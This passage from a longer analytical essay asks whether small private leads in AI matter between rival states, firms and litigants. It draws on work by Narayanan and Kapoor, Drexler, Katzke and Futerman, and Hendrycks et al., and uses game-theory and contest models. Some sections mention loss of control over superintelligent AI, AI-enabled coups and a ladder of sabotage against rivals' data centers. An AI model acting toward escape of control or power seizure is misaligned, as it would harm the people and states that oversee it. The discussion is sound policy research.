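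This is a good answer to races in which rivals cut corners on safety, but it leaves out races in which everyone behaves safely and still wants to be ahead. Two election campaigns whose AI never broke a rule or caused an accident would still compete for the same seat.

The essay's discussion of competition between countries also focuses on accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for governments to race each other, because a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, set off no arms race. Their conclusion depends heavily on this focus on accidents. States raced to build nuclear weapons because each feared the other's lead, whatever the risk of accidents at home. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that governments in a great-power conflict might accept more accidents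 to make their own AI industry the global winner, but as of April 2025 they had found no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI.

Other passages are about who holds power over whom, not only about total welfare. Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule among the large risks of AI as a normal technology. They consider these risks far more important than the catastrophes that worry people who expect superintelligence. In their account, the danger comes from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests.

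The same concern shapes their policy advice. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licenses to build it or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They object partly because such limits would leave the market to a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same model, and a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They instead recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and want defenders of all kinds to have good AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want several independent parties to have the best systems, because they fear a coup by people with sole access to them.

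So the suspicion is wrong about what Narayanan and Kapoor value, though more accurate about what they explain. They warn that power may become concentrated, but they do not work out how an actor with somewhat better AI would beat a rival, or how much better its AI would have to be. Wide availability removes the advantage of exclusive access to a model, but two parties that can rent the same model may still differ in how much computing power they can afford and how well they use it.

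### A lead of a few months

The writer Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of slow economic change but rejected its conclusions about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what dangerous abilities will emerge. He thought this could justify preventing companies from selling some of their products.

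The reply concedes that someone who wants to attack a computer network does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. This agrees with one premise of the case for small private leads, that a single group can use a capability effectively while everyone else has barely begun. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their optimism about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a new capability and on how well society prepares, and that it never rested on slow diffusion.

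Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence about defense from the history of software security. For years, automated tools have found flaws in programs far faster than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools heavily, which improved security for everyone. During the transition, though, attackers briefly had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are especially exposed.

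If that pattern repeats, defenders catch up and most of society survives. But a contest with a fixed date could fall before they catch up. An attack that disables one party's computers the week before an election achieves its aim even if good defenses arrive a year later.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months, and that the public is at most a few months behind. They conclude that keeping AI from spreading would gain too little time to justify the loss of liberty, and that governments should use the time to strengthen their defenses. Someone who thinks small leads matter can accept the estimate and draw a different conclusion, because three months may cover most of an election campaign even though it is little time to protect every hospital in a country.

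The estimate for the public would no longer hold if the leading companies kept their strongest models for their own use.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan are less critical of states seeking advantage over one another than the rest of their argument might suggest. They call American export controls on AI chips a "modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep their lead in innovation. They object that the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They treat a government's wish to stay ahead as ordinary and do not ask how much its lead would help in a conflict.

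### Chess, forecasting and irreducible error

Other critics reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and stresses how much superintelligent AI could change. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AI could become superintelligent in any useful sense. They say AI should be compared with people who use AI, and in most fields they do not expect AI working alone to be far ahead of them.

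The best chess programs beat every human player, and a human who works with one can hardly do better than follow its moves. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that few real tasks reward fast calculation over long sequences of moves the way chess does. Many tasks also have a high irreducible error, meaning error that remains however skilled the performer is, because the outcome depends partly on chance. If trained people are already close to that limit, even a much better AI has little room to outperform them.

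Narayanan and Kapoor predicted from this argument that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A standard measure of forecasting makes the first prediction more precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is p, and a forecaster says q, the forecaster's average score is

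p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error that skill can remove. Suppose p is 0.6 for some election. On average, a perfect forecaster, who says 0.6, scores 0.24, and a team that says 0.7 scores 0.25. The team's forecast is off by ten percentage points, but its score is only about 4 percent worse.

If most forecasting is like this, the value of a private lead in forecasting depends on what the forecasts are for. Irreducible error protects the weaker side in a single contest, but much less in a long series of them. Suppose the perfect forecaster and the team bet against each other at a price between their estimates, and the team pays 65 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins. The contract is worth 60 cents on average, so the perfect forecaster gains 5 cents on average. It still loses money 60 percent of the time in a single election,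 but over 1,000 separate bets of the same kind, it is almost certain to finish ahead.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 forecast of rapid AI progress, disputed the idea that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. He argued that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on humans to get the best possible forecasting scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never based the claim on biology. They argued that people forecast well because of training, data and tools, and that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could not predict elections. They added that the irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling lowers it for everyone. They claim that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a trained team with simple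 tools can extract almost all the predictive value from the data.

The reply answers Alexander's point about coincidence, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If AI improves people's tools, it also raises the human standard that AI has to beat. The original essay also admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means being more or less confident than the evidence supports. A fair test would give AI systems and trained teams the same unresolved questions, and would specify in advance the teams' tools and what difference in scores counts as meaningful. Without a threshold for the scores, each side could claim that a narrow win for AI supports its view.

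A contest between rivals would seldom set AI against unaided people. Both sides would use people and AI together, so the question is whether the side with better AI would forecast better. If forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling, the two sides would stay close, for the same reason that performance ceilings let followers catch up in Pilz and colleagues' model.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize that their prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act "against their own self-interest". They criticize experiments in which people who were persuaded gave up nothing or, at most, a £20 bonus that went to charity. Talking someone into a dangerous act is harder, but election campaigns seldom attempt anything so difficult. They try to move undecided voters between candidates those voters already find acceptable, and to get supporters to the polls. So even if the prediction is correct, we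 would learn little from it about whether better AI wins elections.

### Lawsuits when both sides have AI

The normal-technology view comes closest to a theory of relative gains in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). The paper distinguishes between the inputs to legal work, such as hours and software, its outputs, such as motions and contracts, and the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case. AI can make every document cheaper without lowering the cost of winning, because the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whether your lawyers are better than the other side's.

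When both sides in a lawsuit become more productive, Curl and colleagues write, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward". Each side must write more and better briefs to keep the same chance of winning. The same is true of the two armies that AI doubled in size while the province they disputed stayed the same. The two sides can together spend more than the prize is worth. Curl and colleagues report that in a 2017 survey, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side to litigate.

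Their historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant documents. The side that holds the documents knows what is in them and wants to reveal as little as possible. The other side can demand far more than it needs, which forces its opponent to spend time and money searching. The holder can retaliate by producing so much paper that the important pages are hard to find. One party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make opposing lawyers sick as they read.

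Computers could have made all this cheaper, since searching a digital archive takes less time than reading boxes of paper. They also multiplied the number of documents to search. The figures suggest that discovery stayed expensive:

- Where parties use discovery, it accounts for roughly a third to a half of all litigation costs.
- Companies in the Fortune 200 reported that their average litigation costs, in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.
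- A trade association of civil defense lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page that reached trial.

These numbers are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The Fortune 200 figures cover all litigation costs in large cases, so more lawsuits, higher stakes or more expensive lawyers could explain the 74 percent rise. The page count comes from an association whose members represent defendants, who have reason to complain about discovery. Curl and colleagues say that the evidence is limited and that causal claims about digitization are difficult. Still, the figures count against any confident prediction that cheaper document work must lead to cheaper lawsuits.

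Some legal work, such as drafting a will, involves no opponent, and there AI can simply save money. Contracts are partly a contest. Both parties can benefit from a well-designed merger, but their lawyers also try to outmaneuver each other over what to disclose and how to word it. From 1996 to 2016, American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages. The added length is not necessarily waste, because some of it may protect clients against real new risks, as the legal scholar John Coates argues.

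The upward shift depends on both sides adopting AI. The paper gives less attention to what happens when only one side does. Its main point relevant to that case is that a party with higher costs will, other things being equal, settle on worse terms.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning $1 million at trial, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. The plaintiff does better by settling for more than $300,000, which is the expected award minus the cost of a trial. The defendant does better by settling for less than $700,000. If they settle at the midpoint, the defendant pays $500,000. Suppose also that AI halves trial costs for whichever side has it, without changing the chance of winning.

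| Who uses AI | Plaintiff's trial cost | Defendant's trial cost | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $200,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Both sides | $100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Defendant only | $200,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Defendant only, who also uses it to burden the plaintiff | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

When both sides use AI, a trial becomes cheaper but the settlement stays at $500,000, so neither side is better off. They could save money only if the case went to trial, and Curl and colleagues warn that extra legal work may use up those savings. When only the defendant uses AI, the plaintiff loses $50,000 even though the merits of the case haven't changed. If the defendant also uses AI to flood the plaintiff with requests, the plaintiff loses another $50,000. The loss rises and falls with the difference between the two sides' costs. If the case goes to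 a verdict, however, a slight advantage in front of the jury can decide the whole award.

Debt collection lawsuits are already one-sided. Collectors use technology to buy up old debts and file claims cheaply, and the number of these suits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims are meritless and responding is not complicated. An AI system could help them fill in the response form, but state laws against practicing law without a license may prohibit it from giving advice about a particular case. Curl and colleagues say it is unclear how these laws apply to AI tools, so companies may decide not to offer this help to the people who need it most. Collectors can afford lawyers, so they can use AI under a lawyer's supervision.

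If that happens, collectors will have a private lead that does not come from better technology. The model that could defend the debtor exists, and anyone can rent it for other purposes, but the law prevents its use in this contest. The lead could last for years, since it would end only when a legislature or court changed the rules.

The paper's proposed remedies would reduce the advantage of outspending an opponent. Judges can appoint a neutral expert, paid by both sides, in place of rival experts who argue for their clients. They can also put a neutral official, called a special master, in charge of discovery. These measures depend on a court with authority over both parties, which rival states don't have.

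### The excluded case of military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left war out of *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that military AI involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Their analysis therefore omits the contest in which being slightly behind could matter most. They promised to elaborate on their views in later work but did not specify a study of war, and they do not appear to have published one by late 2026.

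Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the United States Military Academy, addressed the omission in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He accepts that AI may diffuse slowly through businesses and hospitals, which risk lawsuits and lost customers if they adopt it too soon. But he argues that war rewards even marginal advantages in speed or precision, so commanders prepare for the possibility that the enemy is moving faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "speed wins" and orders a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

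Armies also avoid many of the consequences that make firms cautious. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, and taxpayers bear the loss if some of the projects fail. Civilians near a battlefield face much worse harm. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel's military increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Even if every target was lawful, each new one could lead to a strike that killed bystanders. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well the systems work.

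Sullivan gives good reasons to expect armies to adopt AI sooner than hospitals do. He offers less support for the claim that marginal advantages bring benefits. The distinction Curl and colleagues draw between output and outcome also applies here. A list of targets is an output, and its length does not show whether the war is going better for the side that made it.

Evidence also suggests that military adoption is harder than the Pentagon's orders imply. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants. The two accounts are compatible, since a government may press its forces to adopt AI because they are slow to do so. The threat to review the funding of exercises makes more sense if some units would otherwise leave AI out of them.

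The rivalry could still be dangerous if adoption were slow, because armed forces that needed eight years to make full use of a new system would be two years ahead of a rival that needed ten.

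## The case that large shared gains make rivalry less worthwhile

Rivals still have a reason to compete when adoption is slow, because either side can adopt AI faster than the other. A different argument for restraint is that if AI makes everyone many times richer, a country with a secure share of the new wealth has little to gain by fighting for the rest and a great deal to lose.

The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and developed it in a 2024 article of the same title. "Paretotopian" refers to Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler hopes for a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present, whatever their rank in it.

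### Dividing a much larger total

Drexler starts with two actors who each own half a unit of resources. As long as the total is fixed, one actor's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but a greedy actor can still do great harm. An actor that takes 90 percent of the new total has 1.35 units and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it started with.

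If the total grows a thousandfold, an actor that takes 90 percent leaves the other with 100 units, or 200 times its original holding. Taking 90 percent also adds little compared with what the actor would gain from an equal split. Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, a common way to express the idea that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. On this scale, an equal split of the thousandfold total improves each side's position by 6.9 points, and taking 90 percent would add only another 0.6. If the total grows by 50 percent, an equal split adds only 0.4 points, so the extra 0.6 from taking 90 percent is larger than the gain from sharing equally.

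Drexler adds that greed is risky because other actors will resist anyone who tries to take nearly everything, and the conflict may destroy more than the winner gains. He therefore thinks each side does best to aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair.

This argument depends on the speed of the expansion as well as its size. The 2024 article puts normal world growth at about 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which a thousandfold expansion takes 200 years. No government plans that far ahead. Governments make a long series of decisions about modest gains, and in each one a rival's greed could still leave them worse off. Drexler accepts that his argument needs decision-makers to face the whole expansion as a single choice. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change economies over decades, that choice may never arise, even if the total gain eventually becomes enormous.

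### How likely victory would have to be

Suppose two equal states can split everything evenly or fight for it. The winner takes the whole total and the loser is left with 0.01. A state should fight only if its chance of winning, multiplied by what it would gain over an equal split, exceeds its chance of losing multiplied by what it would lose. The chance of winning therefore has to be above

loss / (loss + gain)

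If total wealth is 1 and utility is logarithmic, victory doubles a state's wealth from 0.5 to 1, a utility gain of 0.69. Defeat cuts its wealth from 0.5 to 0.01, a loss of 3.91. Fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 3.91/4.60, or about 85 percent. If total wealth is 100, victory still doubles the state's wealth, so the gain is still 0.69. But defeat now cuts its wealth from 50 to 0.01, a loss of 8.52, and the threshold rises to about 92 percent.

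If utility is linear, so that every unit of wealth counts equally, the threshold is close to one half in both cases. A state with linear utility would fight if the odds were slightly in its favor, whatever the total wealth.

In the logarithmic case, a state is cautious mostly because it fears ruin, and that fear is already strong when the total is 1. When the total is a hundred times larger, the risk of defeat that a state will accept falls from 15 to 7.5 percent, but only because the loser gets none of the growth. If the loser kept 1 percent of the total in both cases, the acceptable risk would stay at 15 percent however large the total became.

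Drexler concedes in a footnote to his article that, under logarithmic utility, going from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. He replies that real people care much more about the smaller gain, because some of their wants can be satisfied. Someone who has $100 million can already buy nearly everything the next $100 million would pay for.

To see how much this matters, suppose a state with wealth w has satisfaction w/(1 + w), which equals 1/2 when w is 1 and rises toward a ceiling of 1 as wealth grows. The table gives the chance of winning above which the state does better by fighting.

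| Utility | Total 1, loser keeps 0.01 | Total 100, loser keeps 0.01 | Total 100, loser keeps 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Logarithmic | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| With a ceiling | 66% | 99% | 98% |

If a state's wants are satiable, abundance makes rivalry less worthwhile, as Drexler argues. A state with 50 units already has nearly everything it wants, so it would gamble them for 100 only if it were almost certain to win, even if defeat would leave it twice as rich as it was at the start.

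All of these thresholds assume that the loser is left with very little. By Powell's result about war, a state has more reason to worry about a rival's gains when attackers lose little by using force. AI could reduce those losses, for instance by replacing soldiers with drones or making cyberattacks hard to trace. Suppose a failed attack leaves the attacker with 40 of its 50 units. It should then attack if its chance of winning is above 24 percent under logarithmic utility, or above 33 percent with the ceiling. Abundance therefore does little to prevent an attack when the attacker would keep most of what it has after losing, and the other side, knowing this, has good reason to care who is ahead.

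Drexler sees the problem and hopes that technology will also solve it. He thinks AI could help to build effective defenses that could not be used to attack, so that one country's wealth would no longer threaten another's security. He calls this conclusion important but leaves the detailed case for it to later work. His argument depends heavily on it, because if nobody could attack successfully, Powell's states would have no reason to worry about relative gains, with or without a thousandfold expansion.

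### People who want to be first

The argument fails for an actor that values rank itself. If coming first is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and coming second nothing, then at every level of wealth the actor prefers competing to a secure tie when its chance of winning is above 50 percent. Some prizes also cannot be divided. For example, a richer country still has only one president at a time.

Drexler thinks abundance would make inequality somewhat less painful. In his talk, he describes a future in which billionaires are still the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He is less confident about people who want power over others, a wish he calls "problematic".

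Satisfying people's material wants could even make rank more important to them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI meets more needs cheaply, people will put more of their effort into competing for status. Their prediction is about consumers, but the same could be true of rulers. The people who decide whether to go to war usually have all the food, housing and medical care they want, so making their country richer may do little to change what they personally stand to gain from victory.

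### Governments that seek a lead

Since 2022, American policy has moved toward seeking a larger technological lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that it had to keep as large a lead as possible in fields such as advanced chips.

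Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Older studies of relative gains needed cases in which a government accepts a loss to hold another country back, and controls like these come close. American firms lose sales, and the United States accepts that loss partly to slow China down. It is unclear from the controls whether officials want to be ahead for its own sake or fear what China's armed forces would do with the chips.

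The Trump administration made the goal more explicit. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by the president that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats this dominance as a foundation of national security. The president also values absolute gains, since he looks forward to new industries and scientific discoveries, but unchallenged dominance is a relative goal that other countries cannot share.

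The administration has not pursued this goal consistently. It loosened the chip controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

These policies do not refute Drexler, who said in 2018 that serious policy discussion did not yet have room for the expansion he expected, and that governments would reconsider only when they could see it coming. But the policies do show that growing confidence in AI has not yet had the effect he hoped for, since a president who describes AI as the start of a new age of discovery has concluded from this that his country must dominate it.

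### A formula for rivalry

Catalini and colleagues express the motive behind such policies in a formula. Country i's security is

U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where mᵢ is the capability of its own AI, mⱼ is the capability of its rival's, and ψ is a "rivalry coefficient", the weight that the country gives to its rival's progress. If both countries' capabilities rise by 10, each country's security changes by 10(1 − ψ). At ψ = 0.5, both are 5 points more secure. At ψ = 1, the shared gain is worth nothing to either of them, and above 1 it leaves both worse off.

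The coefficient ψ can be written in terms of Grieco's k. Dividing his formula, U = V − k(W − V), by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W, so ψ equals k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to a ψ of 0.5, and a k of 3 to 0.75. However large k becomes, ψ stays below 1, so Grieco's states always see some value in an equal gain. His formula cannot describe a more competitive country, with a ψ of 1 or more.

Catalini and colleagues use the formula to explain why countries might neglect safety. If making AI safer slows its progress, a country that pauses for safety falls behind a rival that does not. They call this a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that both sides will reduce safety to the minimum they can tolerate.

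The formula alone is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose racing raises a country's own capability by 4 points. Its security then rises by 4 whatever its rival does, even if ψ is zero, because ψ measures how much one country's progress hurts the other. At ψ = 0.5, each country loses 2 points when its rival races, so if both race, both end up 2 points more secure than if neither had, and neither has reason to regret racing.

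These numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma only when combined with the danger that careless development creates for everyone. Suppose each country that races imposes an expected loss of 3 points on both. Racing still brings a country 1 point more than holding back, but if both race, each ends up 4 points worse off than if neither did. If each racer instead imposed an expected loss of more than 4 points, a country would be better off holding back whatever its rival did. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous a race would be compared with what a country expects to gain from it.

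### How a race could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is large enough to change states' incentives. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions imply that racing is a bad idea.

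If superintelligence would make nuclear deterrence useless, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence and consider attacking it before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this risk in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. It might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given how much computing power and electricity it would need. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning themselves, but then the race would be so close that the United States could not slow down for safety without risking a loss. Spying would not solve the problem, because rivals who could steal the leader's research would erase its lead, while those who couldn't would have more reason to attack.

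A state that got past these dangers could still lose control of the system. It would have built something able to defeat the armed forces of great powers, and built it very quickly, since slower progress would let others catch up. Even if the system obeyed its owners, they could use it for the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, better known as a stag hunt. In the traditional story, two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and would leave only for fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with the following payoffs, listing A's first.

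| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A should hold back too, because 10 is more than 2. If B races, A should race, because 1 is more than 0. In a stag hunt like this one, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma A would race whatever B did. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that a treaty could work even if inspectors were far from certain to catch a violation.

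Another example in the paper is much less encouraging. The United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The two examples differ because this one leaves out the risks of war and of a coup, and assumes that the United States would win. Whether a treaty needs 11 percent trust or 90 percent depends on the size of those risks, which nobody can estimate well.

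An inspection that proves a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal military secrets. This problem is smaller when a banned project looks different from ordinary activity and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, since it would need the very largest data centers. This seems optimistic, because the companies that build the most capable models also sell AI to the public, and an outsider cannot easily tell what a large data center is doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

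### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more skeptical of trust. They think that without a credible threat of force, states will break their treaties, because armed forces want the abilities a treaty would ban. In their account, rivals restrain each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a counterpart to Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project.

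They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies gather information about the project.
2. Agents or hackers secretly degrade the training of the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or its power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data center itself.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

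A rival has a motive to act against the leader whether or not the leader can control its AI, because the rival would be in danger either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for power would fail because data centers are too hard to defend. Building one deep underground would take several extra years and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

In terms of the earlier example, sabotage lowers the chance of winning everything, which makes an even split more attractive. But a state that can damage a rival's project at little risk to itself may do so when the rival has only a modest lead, or after mistaking a commercial service for a military project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance what would provoke them, allow inspections and build large data centers away from cities.

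Even if MAIM works, it deters only attempts at a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage states to compete in other ways, by making their own chips and drones and putting AI into their armed forces. A small private lead in these areas would not provoke an attack, so states would still have reason to seek such a lead.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the threat of an attack on a rival's AI project is reliable. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over data centers that look harmless. But they don't rule out such a strike. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could provoke a similar response.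 This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a leader who doubts the threat may go ahead and discover too late that it was real.

### Is there a race to stop?

The three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title are that a country loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI. They cite Drexler's article and accept that abundance could remove much of the scarcity that makes countries fight. But growth can also be destabilizing if some countries grow faster than others. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each of two governments may believe it is ahead and could win.

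They also question whether China is racing. They find little public evidence that it is making a determined effort to reach superintelligence first, and they see the United States' repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that it hasn't fully committed to a race either. Much of the talk of a race comes from American officials and technology companies, some of which benefit from it. If this is right, cooperation in the stag hunt has not yet failed, and the greatest danger is that China will start racing because Americans talk about winning. But this evidence covers only what China does openly, and a secret project would leave few public signs.

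Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a related argument about safety rules. Some politicians and companies want to abolish these rules so that their country can move faster. Abiri replies that the country would permanently give up the protection of oversight for a lead that rivals would close within months. This argument is persuasive if the goal is long-term dominance, but less so if a short lead is enough.

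### Promises to share

A state might feel less need to race if it could count on a share of the winner's gains. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States find credible ways to commit to sharing the benefits of advanced AI and respecting other countries' sovereignty. Such a commitment would give other states the secure share that Drexler's argument requires.

The offer does not have to be completely trustworthy to be worth accepting. Suppose A offers B half of 100 units if B stops racing, but will leave B with 0.01 if it breaks its promise. If B races, it has an even chance of winning everything or ending up with 0.01. Under logarithmic utility, B should accept if it thinks A is more than 54 percent likely to keep its promise. If A offers only 10 units, B needs to be 67 percent sure. Under linear utility, B would have to be certain that A would keep its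 promise to accept even half.

But B may have no grounds for such confidence. Patell and Guest's objection to promises of restraint applies equally to promises of money, because nobody could make A pay once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could hold when survival is at stake.

One response is to share control from the start. Some proposals, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would have an international consortium develop the most advanced AI. Each member would have its own people inside the project and would not have to wait for a payment from the winner. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control and which the Soviet Union rejected. Rendall and colleagues expect the AI proposals to meet some of the same obstacles.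 A leading country would also have to give up its lead before it knew whether the others would cooperate.

They see better prospects for sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans. Similarly, a country that discovers how to control advanced AI has a reason to tell its rivals, and they have a reason to use what they learn, so neither side has to trust a promise. Methods that also make AI more useful may be an exception, since a rival that adopted them could become a stronger competitor.

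## How much a small advantage changes the odds of winning

A small gain in strength makes a rival far more dangerous in some contests than in others. In the earlier example of Powell's argument, A's lead of 160 units to 140 could tempt it to attack only if the odds of winning rose steeply with a small advantage. Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning based on both sides' strength or effort.

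### Two formulas for the odds

The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege such as a monopoly. If the two sides bring strengths x and y to the contest, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness. At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, as in a raffle where each unit of strength is one ticket. At a higher m, the same advantage in strength gives the stronger side a better chance of winning.

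| Decisiveness | 1% stronger | 10% stronger | Twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 50.2% | 52% | 67% |
| m = 2 | 50.5% | 55% | 80% |
| m = 5 | 51.2% | 62% | 97% |
| m = 20 | 55% | 87% | almost 100% |
| m without limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As a rule of thumb, a side that is 1 percent stronger than its rival has a chance of winning about m/4 percentage points above 50 percent. In Powell's example, A would have a 53 percent chance of winning if m were 1. The 75 percent chance that tempts it to attack requires an m of about 8. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". If the winner takes everything both sides own, the richer side gains on average from fighting only if m is above 1 and the fighting does little damage.

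The exponent m can also describe how much luck affects the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions* (2012) that the ratio form follows if each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a certain kind of random factor, and the better performance wins. Less randomness means a higher m. With no randomness, the stronger side always wins, however small its advantage. An auction works this way, because a bid one dollar higher wins the whole prize.

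Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − y)))

Here s measures how much each unit of difference matters. Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything, even if its opponent makes hardly any. A country that surrenders usually keeps something, since the victor cannot easily find and carry off all the spoils. He thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground between well-informed armies that never tire, and the difference form suited contests with hiding places, poor information and exhausted victors.

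The choice of formula affects what happens when AI strengthens both sides. Suppose one side starts with a strength of 110 and the other with 100.

| Effect of AI | Strengths | Leader's chance, ratio form (m = 5) | Leader's chance, difference form (s = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 and 100 | 62% | 55% |
| Doubles both | 220 and 200 | 62% | 60% |
| Adds 100 to both | 210 and 200 | 56% | 55% |

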